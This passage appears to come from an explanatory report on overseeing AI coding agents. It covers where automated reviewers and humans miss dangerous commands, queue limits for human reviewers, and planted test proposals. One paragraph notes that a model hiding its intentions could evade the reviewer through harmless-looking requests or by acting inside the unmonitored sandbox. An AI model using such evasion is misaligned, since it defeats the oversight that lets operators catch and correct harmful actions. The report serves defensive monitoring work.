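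In both Claude Code and Codex, the agent and the automated reviewer usually come from the same developer and may miss similar problems. They can also lack the same information. If neither the user's messages nor the agent's command mentions the quarterly report, the reviewer can't determine that the table matters. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help, but the engineer might recognise the table's name.

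None of the published tests measures this overlap directly. Auto mode missed a larger share of Claude's real mistakes than of the invented data leaks, as one would expect if the errors overlapped. But Anthropic explains most of the misses it examined differently, saying that the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Also, somebody had noticed each of the 52 real mistakes, so the sample leaves out any that people missed too.

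People and models can also miss the same problems. In the experiment, the 1,053 paid testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the ones it missed. Adding a tester's approval to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Fixed rules are useful alongside models because the two fail in different ways. AWS advises companies to let ordinary rule-based software decide how risky an action is, because an attacker's text could mislead a language model that reads it. Claude Code combines the two approaches. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, and no mode automatically approves certain actions. The company in the example could forbid its agents to delete tables overnight.

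Trębacz and colleagues also point out that a model hiding its intentions could evade the reviewer by writing a harmless-looking request or by doing its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

### Limits and tests for human reviewers

Automated review leaves people with fewer requests, but those are likely to be the difficult ones. The company still has to make sure its reviewers can handle them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of agents can fail.

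One remedy is to limit each reviewer's load. The queue formula gives a starting point. If the engineer can answer μ requests an hour and the company wants an average delay of no more than W hours, requests should arrive at a rate of at most

μ − 1/W.

If the engineer can answer 30 requests an hour and the target is ten minutes, the limit is 30 − 6 = 24 requests an hour, or twelve of the company's agents. Beyond that, the software could start fewer tasks or bring in a second reviewer. This limit controls only the delay, and the engineer may start to miss things well before she reaches it. Turan's capacity of 25 requests was an assumption, so the company would have to measure how many requests she can handle before that happens.

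The company should also track the age of the oldest unanswered request, because average response times cover only answered requests. If the engineer goes home at six, the day's average can stay at ten minutes all night while a request the agent sent at 2 a.m. goes unanswered. Under the queue model, a ten-minute average means that only about 5% of requests take more than half an hour, so a request that has waited that long during the working day is worth an alert. AWS recommends logging when the software notifies a reviewer and when she responds, and those timestamps provide the necessary data.

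Neither measure shows whether she reads what she approves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, suggests checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong but harmless proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the draft would class the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. A bank could then no longer describe it as an agent that gets human approval for every important action.

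Planted requests take little time. Suppose the engineer gets 100 requests a day and two of them are tests, which the software discards even if she approves them. At two minutes each, the tests take four minutes a day. After 25 working days she has seen 50 tests, and if she caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 11 percentage points. The tests should cover many kinds of mistake, because practice with planted targets mostly helps people find similar targets.

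The company could also plant half of the tests when her queue is short and half when it is long, to find out whether a backlog makes her less careful. With 25 tests in each group, only a drop of more than about 22 percentage points would stand out from chance, so detecting a smaller drop would take several months of tests or several reviewers.
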